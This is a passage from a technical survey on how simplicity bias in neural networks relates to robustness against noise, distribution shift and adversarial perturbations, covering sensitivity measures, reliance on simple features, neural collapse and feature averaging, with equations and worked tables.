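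$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{p_N(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_i(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the predictor when it reaches example $i$, and $p_N$ is the final predictor. A function the network can learn from a few examples has a short description.

### The measures can disagree

Chang and colleagues compared two of these measures, the frequency ratio and total variation, on the same networks. They fine-tuned image encoders from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on CIFAR-10. In the ResNets they replaced each ReLU with a smoother curve, controlled by a parameter $\beta$ that equals 1 for an ordinary ReLU and falls as the curve gets smoother. As $\beta$ went from 1 to 0.6 in a ResNet-50, the frequency ratio rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42, while total variation stayed at 0.31 or 0.32.

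One reason is that total variation depends on the size of a function's outputs as well as its shape. Between 0 and 1, the straight line $10x$ has a total variation of 10, while the wave $\sin(4\pi x)$, which goes through two cycles, has a total variation of 8. Chang and colleagues add that low frequencies dominate the network's overall response. A large drop in its sensitivity to fine detail therefore barely affects the total.

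Low sensitivity can also conflict with using few inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on artificial sentences containing "sparse" tokens, which always agreed with the label, and "frequent" tokens, of which only a majority did. In one version, each sentence had three sparse tokens, and three of its five frequent tokens agreed with the label. Changing one token could overturn that majority, so a model that used the frequent tokens had a sensitivity of 0.29, compared with 0 for one that used the sparse tokens. In the other version, each sentence had one sparse token, and 12 of its 17 frequent tokens agreed. Using the frequent tokens then gave a sensitivity of 0, compared with 0.03 for the sparse token. The transformer learned the less sensitive solution in both versions, although in the second this meant using many more tokens.

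Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose a measure called noise stability, which disturbs all the inputs at once instead of one at a time, as average sensitivity does. For several language models, they used both measures to calculate upper limits on how much of the model's function depends on complicated interactions among about 15 or more tokens. The limits from average sensitivity were 0.19 for RoBERTa and 0.04 for BERT, while noise stability gave 0.02 for both. These results are consistent because an upper limit can be loose, but a reader who saw only the average sensitivity limits might conclude that RoBERTa was nearly five times as complex as BERT.

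### Relying on one simple feature

The best-known evidence that simplicity bias harms robustness comes from datasets Shah and colleagues designed, in which several features predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity. One synthetic dataset has 50 coordinates. The first is a linear feature, with positive examples between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between $-1$ and $-0.1$. The other 49 are independent 5-slab features. In the image version, each input joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks.

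Shah and colleagues tested which parts of the input a network uses by replacing one part of each test input with the same part from a randomly chosen input and keeping the label. The replacement still looks normal but carries no information about the label. The network depends on that part if its performance drops to chance, and ignores the part if its performance doesn't change.

The score measured how well the networks' outputs separated the two classes, with 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Randomising the linear coordinate cut the score to 0.50, whereas randomising all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1.00. The result was the same with 249 slabs. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit and not on the photograph. They could have used the photographs, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy from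 the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each input has one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and $d-2$ noise coordinates. After a constant number of training steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab coordinate, which have hardly moved from their random starting values. A likely reason is that networks learn simple patterns first, and once one fits the data, the loss is too low to drive much further learning.

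If a classifier takes a majority vote over all 50 coordinates, an attacker has to change about 25 of them to overturn the result. If each needs the same change, the perturbation must be $\sqrt{25} = 5$ times as long in $\ell_2$ as one that changes a single coordinate. The required length grows like $\sqrt{d}$ with the number of coordinates $d$. For the trained networks it stays constant, because the attacker has to change only one coordinate.

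Shah and colleagues tested this with universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on many inputs. Nearly all of the $\ell_2$ budget went into the simplest part of the input, with 99.6% in the linear coordinate for the synthetic data and 99.3% in the digit for the image version. On the synthetic data, networks with different architectures had essentially the same universal perturbation, which may be another reason why attacks transfer.

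These percentages confirm the randomisation test but add little to it, since an attacker gains nothing by changing a part of the input that the network ignores. The network is easy to fool because it ignores the other 49 coordinates, which together could have outweighed the one under attack. The experiments don't show that simple features are inherently fragile. A network that relied on a single slab coordinate would probably be even easier to fool, because the classes alternate over short distances along that coordinate.

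Real photographs seldom contain a simple feature that predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear coordinate noisy, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab coordinates that allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the noisy coordinate alone and scored 94% to 95% on test data. This makes the result more relevant to real data, although the 7-slab coordinates had only a small advantage of 5 points, and a larger one might have changed the outcome.

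Adversarially trained networks were only somewhat more robust. They combined several simple features but still ignored all the complex ones. This also limits purification. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that adversarial training mostly purifies features that clean training has already found, and in these datasets clean training never finds the complex features.

Teney and colleagues repeated the image test with similar collages of digits and photographs. An ordinary ReLU network again relied on the digits, and its accuracy from the photographs alone was no better than guessing (10%). They then searched for an activation function that would make networks use the photographs instead. Replacing the ReLU with this function shifted reliance towards the photographs, though accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone. With long enough training, the network still ended up relying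 mainly on the digits. The architecture therefore influences which feature a network prefers but doesn't fully determine it.

### When no simple function is robust

A network becomes more robust on Shah and colleagues' data by using more features, but on Allen-Zhu and Li's data it has to ignore most of them on any given input, because only about $k$ of the $d$ patterns are present and the rest add only noise and opportunities for attack. A linear classifier can't ignore the absent patterns, so it withstands $\ell_2$ perturbations only up to about $1/\sqrt{d}$, compared with nearly $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the thresholded classifier. If the natural noise has as large a norm as the signal, the linear classifier performs poorly even on clean inputs.

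A robust network needs a function that is flat near zero, to suppress small disturbances, and almost linear for larger values, to keep the patterns in proportion. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a slightly more complex function, such as a low-degree polynomial, can't do both, because if it is almost linear for strong signals, it must be almost linear for weak ones as well. Cubing each measurement, for example, shrinks a disturbance of 0.01 to 0.000001, but it also distorts the strengths of the patterns, which range from $1/\sqrt{k}$ to 1 in this model. With $k = 25$, the strongest pattern should count 5 times as much as the weakest, and cubing makes it count 125 times as much.

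Their formal lower bound extends the 50% limit on the robust accuracy of neural tangent kernels to polynomials of any fixed degree. It holds even for the easiest form of the data, which is noiseless and linearly separable, and even when the attacker can change each coordinate by only $1/k^{100}$. The adversarially trained two-layer network withstands much larger changes, of about $1/k^{1.76}$.

The exponent of 100 restricts the theorem to extremely sparse data, even though it makes the gap look enormous. A linear classifier is a polynomial of degree one, and it only starts to fail when each of the $d$ coordinates can change by about $1/d$. So $1/k^{100}$ must be at least about $1/d$, which limits $k$ to roughly $d^{1/100}$. Even with two patterns per input, $d$ would have to be around $10^{30}$. For realistic sizes, comparing $1/\sqrt{d}$ with $1/\sqrt{k}$ is more informative, though this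 comparison applies only to linear classifiers.

The lower bound limits what simple functions can do but doesn't determine which solution training will find. A two-layer ReLU network is complex enough to represent the robust solution, yet it still learns dense mixtures under clean training. Some complexity is therefore necessary for robustness on these data, but not sufficient.

### Low sensitivity and random noise

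The evidence in favour of simplicity comes mainly from transformers, which Vasudeva and colleagues compared with other architectures that reached similar training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, noise in a single patch changed a DenseNet-121's prediction in 36.7% of cases and a ResNet-18's in 8.3%, compared with 0.5% and 0.1% for two vision transformers. A ConvMixer, which also divides images into patches but has no attention mechanism, was as sensitive as the ResNet, so patches alone don't explain the difference. On ImageNet, the gap between two large pre-trained networks was much smaller, with 1.9% for a transformer and 3.4% for a convolutional network. The gap between architectures also narrows when the noise covers the whole image instead of one patch.

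The less sensitive networks were more accurate on images with common corruptions. Vasudeva and colleagues tested transformers and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images altered by blur, noise, snow, compression and similar defects. The transformers, which were less sensitive, were more accurate on almost all of the 14 types tested.

Transformers differ from convolutional networks in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that low sensitivity is the cause. Vasudeva and colleagues also trained a transformer to be less sensitive, either by adding noisy images to the training set or by penalising changes in the output when one patch became noisy. Both methods improved its accuracy on corrupted images, particularly those with noise or blur. This is better evidence, although training on noise should help with noise in any case.

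Their theoretical result also concerns random changes. Suppose that each bit of an input keeps its value with probability $\rho$ and otherwise gets a random one. If $S_{\max}$ is the function's highest sensitivity at any input, the probability that its output changes is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \rho^{S_{\max}^2}\right).$$

For the first-bit rule, $S_{\max} = 1$, and with $\rho = 0.9$ the limit is 5%, which is also the exact probability. The majority rule's output changes more often, about 14% of the time. But the majority rule is more robust to deliberate attacks, as a calculation for random 101-bit strings shows.

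| Rule | Average sensitivity | Output changes when each bit has a 10% chance of being redrawn | Output changes when one random bit flips | An attacker who flips one bit can change the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 5% | 1% | 100% |
| Majority | about 8 | 14% | 8% | 16% |

A random flip rarely hits the one bit that the first rule depends on, but an attacker will always flip that bit. The majority rule spreads its dependence over all the bits, so on most inputs no single flip can change the result. A network can therefore have very low average sensitivity because it relies on a few inputs, and that same reliance makes it easy to attack.

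It is unclear whether transformers have this weakness. Vasudeva and colleagues found that sensitivity was fairly even across most token positions in small language models trained from scratch. Haris and colleagues examined larger, pre-trained models on 256-token sequences and found that only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. The first and last tokens had the most influence. The two groups also used different measures.

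Theoretical results support a low-sensitivity bias in transformers, but they don't rule out learning rules like the first-bit one. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that, on long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, if the inputs are long enough, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has some input at which no single bit flip changes its output. The first-bit rule has no such input, so this theory predicts that transformers are practically unable to learn it, but they do learn it in experiments at practical input lengths.

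A bias towards low sensitivity can prevent a transformer from learning the correct rule from noisy training inputs. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that the best predictor of labels from noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true rule. A transformer with this bias then tends to learn that predictor, which gives wrong answers on some clean inputs.

### Different tests on the same networks

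Comparisons between architectures leave many explanations open. Chang and colleagues used a better design, varying the simplicity of one network and testing every version in several ways. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. PGD perturbations are limited to an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.03, about 8/255. Pixle, a score-based attack, rearranges pixels using the network's output scores but not its gradients. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes.

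| $\beta$ | Frequency ratio (higher is simpler) | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Pixle | CIFAR-10.1 accuracy | Mean accuracy over nine corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 41.2% | 15.6% | 90.2% | 79.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 40.7% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 79.5% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 28.1% | 12.8% | 91.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 26.6% | 3.6% | 92.3% | 78.6% |

As the network got simpler, it became less accurate under PGD and more accurate on the new photographs. Its accuracy on corrupted images was highest at a moderate level of simplicity. The results were partly similar for a vision transformer, whose simplicity they controlled by rescaling its normalisation layers. The most complex version had 32.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 17.3% for the simplest, but the unmodified network, whose complexity was between the two, did best on corrupted images.

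The results for Pixle don't follow the same trend as those for PGD. The vision transformer withstood Pixle best when unmodified, and making it more complex lowered its accuracy from 92.6% to 90.6%. ResNet-50 became more robust with a little extra simplicity but far less robust with a lot. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the best setting differs from the one for PGD, not a general rule that simplicity protects against score-based attacks.

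The PGD figures also warrant some caution. Allen-Zhu and Li's clean-trained ResNet-34 had 0.0% accuracy under PGD attacks of nearly the same size, so 41.2% is suspiciously high for a network without adversarial training. ResNet-50 had 88.3% accuracy under BIM, another multi-step attack, but only 53.9% under the one-step FGSM. Multi-step attacks normally do more damage than one-step attacks, so some of these attacks were probably far from the worst case.

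Smoother activation functions also give an attacker smoother gradients to follow, so part of the drop in accuracy under PGD could come from a stronger attack rather than a less robust network. The transfer tests are consistent with this explanation. Perturbations computed on the smoothest ResNet-50 cut an unmodified ResNet-101's accuracy to 53.5%, compared with 55.3% for perturbations from the unsmoothed ResNet-50. But smoother gradients can't explain why the smoothest network also did so badly under Pixle, which doesn't use gradients. Testing all the versions with stronger attacks, such as AutoAttack, would help distinguish a stronger attack from a weaker network.

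Chang and colleagues also conclude that simpler networks are more robust to transferred attacks. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they varied only the network that generated the perturbations and always attacked an unmodified network. The results show that simpler networks are slightly better sources of attacks.

### When the bias suits the data

Teney and colleagues asked which tasks benefit from the simplicity bias of ReLU networks. For each task, they used an outer training loop to learn a new activation function, optimized for accuracy on data outside the inner loop's training set. For image classification, a search that started from the ReLU ended very close to the GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use, and accuracy barely improved. For regression, arithmetic tasks and many tabular datasets, the search found irregular or wave-like functions that gave more complex networks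 and better results. On modular addition, training converged about ten times as fast.

They suggest that simple functions work well for image classification because similar images usually have the same label, whereas in tabular data a small change, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. However, they judged the networks by accuracy on ordinary test images. A network that relies on one fragile feature can score very well on these, so a bias that is nearly ideal for accuracy may still be bad for robustness.

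Marty and colleagues explain how the same bias can help or harm depending on the amount of data. In their account, a network behaves as if it were minimising the total length of two descriptions, one of the function and one of the labels that the function fails to predict. With $N$ training examples, the total is

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\right].$$

A complex function takes more information to specify, but it slightly reduces the information needed to encode each example. For instance, a hypothetical network could classify birds by background, by body shape, or by body shape together with subtle clues about which camera took the photograph.

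| What the function uses | Bits to describe the function | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.5 |
| Body shape | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Body shape and camera clues | 10,000 | 0.1 |

The background gives the shortest total up to 3,000 examples, and body shape does between 3,000 and 90,000. Above 90,000, the network has enough data to justify learning the camera clues, which will fail with a new camera. Simplicity bias is harmful in the first range because it favours the background, but helpful in the second because it keeps the network from using the camera clues.

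Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured MNIST digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was small or large, and it could use the digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark. The colour and watermark were tied to particular environments. They predicted the sample sizes at which networks would switch from one feature to another, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the actual sizes. However, real networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

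The agreement is impressive, but the measure makes it somewhat easier to achieve. Marty and colleagues estimate a feature's description length from how many examples the network needs to learn it, so a feature with a short description is by definition one the network learns from little data. Beyond this, the theory predicts the exact point at which a slower but more accurate feature takes over. The theory applies to changes in where the data come from, which differ from attacks because an attacker looks for the network's weak points after training.

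### Which simplicity helps against which change

The results conflict less when we separate random changes to the input from deliberate ones. Random noise spreads over many directions, most of which barely affect a simple function's output, so low sensitivity helps. An attacker puts the whole perturbation into the directions that affect the output most. To resist this, the network must rely more evenly on several features or discard weak signals, and both can make the function more complex.

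| Kind of simplicity | Noise and corruptions | Data from a new source | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on one easily separated feature | Depends on whether the feature survives | Harmful if the feature stops predicting the label | Harmful |
| A linear or low-degree function | Harmful on sparse data with strong noise | Not tested | Harmful on sparse data |
| Low average sensitivity | Helpful | Not tested | No guarantee of robustness |
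| Preference for low frequencies | Helpful in moderation | Slightly helpful on CIFAR-10.1 | Mostly harmful under gradient attacks |
| Short description | Not tested | Helpful within a range of sample sizes | Not tested |

### Why a simple feature need not be pure

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the dense mixture $Mw^*$ is about as simple as a feature can be. A classifier that uses it takes one weighted sum, which is a single linear piece, and checks the sign. Small random noise hardly affects the result. The mixture is also as impure as a feature can be, since it contains every pattern in the dictionary. Measures of simplicity based on linear pieces or random noise therefore won't reveal a dense mixture. A frequency measure might, because a sum of thousands of photographic patterns probably looks like noise, with a lot of fine detail.

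Pure features aren't always simple either. A slab coordinate in Shah and colleagues' data is a single underlying pattern, yet a classifier needs several linear pieces to use it. The linear coordinate is both pure and simple, and their theorem describes neurons that respond almost exclusively to it. For $d = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants, the norm of the weights on all the noise coordinates is at most about a sixth of the size of the weight on the linear one. Removing those small noise weights would do little to stop an attacker, who can fool the network by changing the one coordinate it relies on.

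## Neural collapse and the averaging of features within a class

Many classifiers keep changing after they label every training image correctly. In this final stage of training, the last-layer activations for all images of a class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this neural collapse and found that networks became more robust as it happened. Small perturbations still fool collapsed networks, even though collapse looks like a very clean form of simplicity. Part of the reason may be feature averaging, in which gradient descent merges the distinct patterns of a class into one neuron.

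### The four properties

Let $h_{i,c}$ be the last-layer activations for training image $i$ of class $c$. Let $\mu_c$ be their mean over the class, $\mu_G$ the mean over all images, and $C$ the number of classes. The network predicts the class with the highest score $\langle w_c, h\rangle + b_c$, where $w_c$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $c$. Papyan and colleagues describe collapse by four properties that the network approaches as training continues:

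- NC1, variability collapse: $h_{i,c} \to \mu_c$, so all images of a class reach the same point. The usual measure is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Zero means complete collapse.
- NC2, equal spacing: the centred means $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approach equal length, and the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$. No set of $C$ vectors can all be further apart in angle. The resulting shape is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.
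- NC3, self-duality: up to a common scale, each weight vector approaches its class's centred mean, $w_c \propto \mu_c - \mu_G$.
- NC4, nearest class centre: the predicted class approaches $\arg\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|_2$, the class whose mean is closest.

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle. Every cat maps to $(1, 0)$, every dog to $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and every horse to $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The centred means are 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of $-\tfrac12$. The three weight vectors point from the centre to the corners, and the boundary between any two classes runs halfway between their corners. With ten classes, the angle is 96.4 degrees and the shape needs nine dimensions.

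This layer is slightly crowded because it holds $C$ class directions in $C-1$ dimensions, but the interference is small. For ten classes, the formula for evenly spread directions, $\sqrt{M/m}$, gives a sensitivity of $\sqrt{10/9} \approx 1.05$, compared with 1 for perpendicular directions.

### The robustness gain in late training

Papyan and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 epochs. The measures of all four properties kept falling during what they call the terminal phase, the period after a network has fitted essentially all its training labels.

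To measure robustness, they used DeepFool to attack 100 test images for each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation $r(x)$ that changes the predicted class, and they averaged $\|r(x)\|_2 / \|x\|_2$ over the images. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this average rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across the combinations. The median increase is about 2.5% of the image's norm. The mean is nearly ten times the median, so a few combinations must have improved far more than the rest.

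The gain in robustness might be smaller against a stronger attack, since DeepFool finds a perturbation that changes the prediction but not always the smallest one. Collapse may also not have caused the gain. The learning rate fell tenfold twice during training and weight decay acted throughout, and either could also explain it. Papyan and colleagues had no comparison network that trained for as long without collapsing.

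They do offer a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Suppose that Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs the activations, and that no class mean is longer than 1. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the error rate falls roughly like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$, and the simplex achieves the largest possible exponent,

$$\beta = \frac{C}{4(C-1)}.$$

The noise causes an error only if it moves the activations at least half the distance from one class mean to another, and the simplex makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. For three classes, half the distance is 0.87. This argument applies to noise added to the last layer, but an attacker changes the pixels.

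### Perturbed images leap to another class

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, measured collapse on attacked images. They trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each, and later added a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then perturbed the training images with ten steps of PGD, usually with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, and recalculated the measures of NC1 to NC4. As a control, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each pixel value.

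The noise barely affected the collapse, but the attack destroyed it. Perturbed images of the same true class no longer formed a cluster, and the class means no longer formed a simplex. Su and colleagues then regrouped the perturbed images by the class the network now predicted. The mean of each new group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of the predicted class, although its length varied. The activations had moved almost all the way to a wrong class rather than into the space between classes. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping.

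With such attacks, some classes receive many more perturbed images than others, which distorts the measures. Su and colleagues therefore also ran targeted attacks that made the network assign each class's images to the next class in a fixed order, and all of these attacks succeeded. The group means again had equal angles between them but unequal lengths, and the images within each group remained scattered.

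The form of the loss partly explains the leap. For an image of class $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the activations is $\sum_c p_c w_c - w_y$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Once a wrong class $b$ has nearly all the probability, the gradient is close to $w_b - w_y$. Under NC3, that direction is parallel to the line from the point for class $y$ to the point for class $b$, so an attack that follows the gradient tends to move the activations along this line. More surprisingly, changing each pixel value by eight brightness levels is enough to cover the distance.

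### Why a tidy last layer allows small attacks

Neural collapse determines the last-layer activations of the training images, but not how quickly activations change as an image moves away from a training example.

Suppose a network has one input $x$, one last-layer activation $h(x)$, and just two training examples, a cat at $x = 0$ and a dog at $x = 1$. The network is fully collapsed if $h(0) = -1$ and $h(1) = 1$. If $h$ rises linearly between these points, an attacker must change the cat's input by 0.5 to reach the boundary at $h = 0$. If $h$ rises from $-1$ to $1$ between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.01$ and then stays flat, a change of 0.005 is enough. The two networks have the same values on all four measures of collapse.

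With many inputs, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the activations by about $J(x)\,\delta$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels. If the activations are a distance $m$ from the nearest boundary, a successful attack needs a length of at least roughly

$$\|\delta\|_2 \gtrsim \frac{m}{\|J\|},$$

where $\|J\|$ is the largest factor by which the network stretches a perturbation along the way. Equal spacing makes $m$ as large as possible for class means of a given length, but collapse places no limit on $\|J\|$ away from the training images.

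The network can be insensitive to input changes in some directions and very sensitive to changes in others. It may map two photographs of dogs to the same point even though most of their pixels differ, while a small perturbation moves either photograph to the point for cats. Random noise rarely aligns with the sensitive directions, which would explain why it did not disrupt the collapse.

Much of the mathematical theory of collapse can't address this problem because it leaves out the inputs. It uses an "unconstrained features model", which treats the last-layer activations as free variables chosen to minimise the loss. Su and colleagues point out that such a model can't represent a perturbed image.

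### Collapse in robust networks

Adversarial training makes the activations collapse on perturbed images too. Su and colleagues trained their networks on PGD examples until clean and robust training accuracy were both perfect. The activations for clean and perturbed training images formed simplices that coincided, though those for perturbed images were more spread out around the corners. A classifier that chose the nearest class mean was also robust to these perturbations.

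These results are for the training set. On test images, the networks' robust accuracy was below 40%, and their activations on perturbed images didn't form a simplex. A network can therefore show almost perfect neural collapse on attacked training images and still misclassify most attacked images it hasn't seen.

Collapse isn't necessary for robustness either. TRADES, another training method for robust networks, minimises

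$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x), y) + \beta\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x), f(\tilde x)),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the perturbed image. The cross-entropy term $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ rewards correct answers on clean images, and the Kullback–Leibler term $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalises any difference between the predicted probabilities for $x$ and $\tilde x$. Su and colleagues used $\beta = 6$. Both terms approached zero, but the measures of collapse remained about ten times as high as under adversarial training, and the class means never approached a simplex.

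In ordinarily trained networks, the damage from an attack seems to build up from layer to layer. Su and colleagues calculated class means at every layer and classified each image by the nearest one. With the means from early layers, this classifier was right on about 40% of perturbed images, while the full network was right on none. In those layers, perturbed images were also as tightly grouped as clean ones. The 40% probably overstates the early layers' robustness, because the attack targeted the full network's output, and an attack on the early-layer classifier would presumably fool it more often.

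### When networks collapse

Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse in networks trained under conditions that favor it, with equal numbers of images per class, no data augmentation and very long training. More recent studies have found that collapse can be slow to appear or may not appear at all.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for neural collapse in four standard tests of group robustness. Robustness here means accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and involves no attacker. They fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT, a language model, on two text datasets. After an early drop, NC1 stayed fairly constant and didn't approach zero, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its value on training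 data was also within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data, whereas collapse normally appears only on training data.

Hill and colleagues had expected collapse to explain why retraining only the last layer on held-out data helps rare groups, but their results suggested that the benefit came from a better balance of groups in that data. The way they measured activations leaves some doubt about the absence of collapse. The ResNet-50 activations had 100,352 dimensions, which matches 2,048 channels at 7 × 7 image positions. A standard ResNet-50 averages over the positions before its last layer, so the averaged activations may have been more collapsed than the reported values suggest.

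The loss function and optimiser also affect neural collapse. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A fully connected network on MNIST fitted all its training labels by epoch 10. Under cross-entropy, however, its within-class spread, measured as $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)$, was still above 0.076 after 600 epochs. When Rupa switched to squared error after 200 epochs, the spread fell below 0.01 at around epoch 300.

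Weight decay of 0.0005 prevented collapse in all three of Rupa's runs, although Papyan and colleagues had used the same value for most of their datasets and seen collapse. Rupa used a different architecture and trained with Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent. Once a network can collapse, the end state seems stable. When Rupa multiplied the last-layer activations by 0.3 or 3 and resumed training, their average length returned to the same value.

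### Averaging the patterns of a class

Collapse merges the images of a class in the activations. Gradient descent can also merge the patterns of a class in a single neuron's weights. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging. In their clustered data, each input is one of $k$ perpendicular centres $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$, plus noise. (Here $\mu_j$ is a point in the input space, not a mean of activations.)

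Since each neuron's weights approach an average of its class's centres, the trained network is, up to scale, approximately

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\Big\langle \sum_{j \in J_+} \mu_j,\; x\Big\rangle\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\Big\langle \sum_{j \in J_-} \mu_j,\; x\Big\rangle\Big),$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the sets of positive and negative clusters. The real network has many neurons, but all those on the positive side are nearly copies of one another, and so are all those on the negative side. The result confirmed, in a slightly different setting, a conjecture from Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*

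A rough explanation starts with the initial weights, which are so small that the network's output is close to zero for every input. All examples therefore have about the same loss and the same influence on the weights. A neuron on the positive side moves towards each positive example on which it fires and away from each negative one. Because the clusters are noisy, it fires on at least a few examples from every cluster, so it moves towards all the positive centres at once. If the network fits one cluster less well than the others, that cluster's examples have a higher loss and a stronger influence until the network fits it equally well.

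In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, high thresholds break this symmetry and let one pattern dominate, but in Li and colleagues' network the thresholds stay near zero, so no cluster dominates.

The proof requires the dimension $d$ to be at least on the order of $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters is ten billion, ignoring constants. The effect can occur in far fewer dimensions, since Li and colleagues also found it in a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

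### Why training prefers the average

Frei and colleagues explain the preference through implicit bias, which is a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training algorithm itself. Their argument builds on a known result about gradient flow. Once a two-layer ReLU network fits its training data well enough, the direction of its weights $\theta$ converges to a stationary point of the problem

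$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac12 \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every training example.}$$

In other words, training leans towards networks that reach a given score with small weights, even without weight decay.

A worked example shows what this favours. Take $d = 10{,}000$ and 100 clusters, 50 in each class, so that every centre has length 100. Each network in the table scores $+1$ or $-1$ at the cluster centres. The size column gives $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$, including thresholds, for the division of the weights between the two layers that makes it smallest. The last column gives the length of the shortest perturbation that reverses the sign of the score at a cluster centre, ignoring noise.

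| Network | Cosine of a neuron with its closest centre | Size of the weights | Shortest successful perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One averaged neuron per class | 0.14 | 0.14 | 10 |
| One neuron per cluster, no thresholds | 1.00 | 1.0 | 14 |
| One neuron per cluster, with thresholds | 1.00 | 100 | 71 |

The averaged network is by far the simplest, since it uses a single weight vector for 50 clusters and needs no thresholds. It is also very accurate on natural inputs, because the noise in an input, which has a length of about 100, shifts each neuron's output by only about 0.07. However, a deliberate perturbation of length 10 reverses the network's answer.

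The robust network in the last row follows a construction by Frei and colleagues. Each neuron fires only when the input is near its centre, so an attacker has to turn one neuron off and another on. A perturbation of length 71 puts the input halfway between two centres, so no classifier could resist longer perturbations at both. Nearly all of this network's size comes from its 100 thresholds.

The neurons in the middle row are pure, each pointing exactly at one centre, yet the network is only slightly more robust than the averaged one. Without thresholds, the attacker can slightly raise the activations of all 50 neurons of the opposite class at once, and every small activation contributes to the output. This agrees with Xing and colleagues' suggestion that robust networks need higher thresholds as well as purified features.

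A stationary point need not be the smallest-norm solution, so the size comparison alone doesn't show which solution training will find. Frei and colleagues prove that, for networks of any width, every stationary point is fragile if there are many clusters and each class has a substantial share of them. They also prove that the same networks classify new data accurately with only slightly more than $k$ training examples. By contrast, if the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust to perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

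### Labels that keep the patterns apart

If averaging happens because one label covers many patterns, finer labels should prevent it. Li and colleagues prove this for their cluster data. They train a network to predict the cluster of each input, and every neuron aligns with a single cluster centre. Adding up the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

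The network in this theorem has no thresholds, but the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, has a similar effect. It raises $e$ to the power of each score, so one large score outweighs many small ones.

Finer labels don't guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues construct a network that names every cluster correctly but remains fragile. Its score for cluster $j$ in class $s$ is

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\Big\langle \mu_j + \sum_{l \in J_s} \mu_l,\; x\Big\rangle\Big).$$

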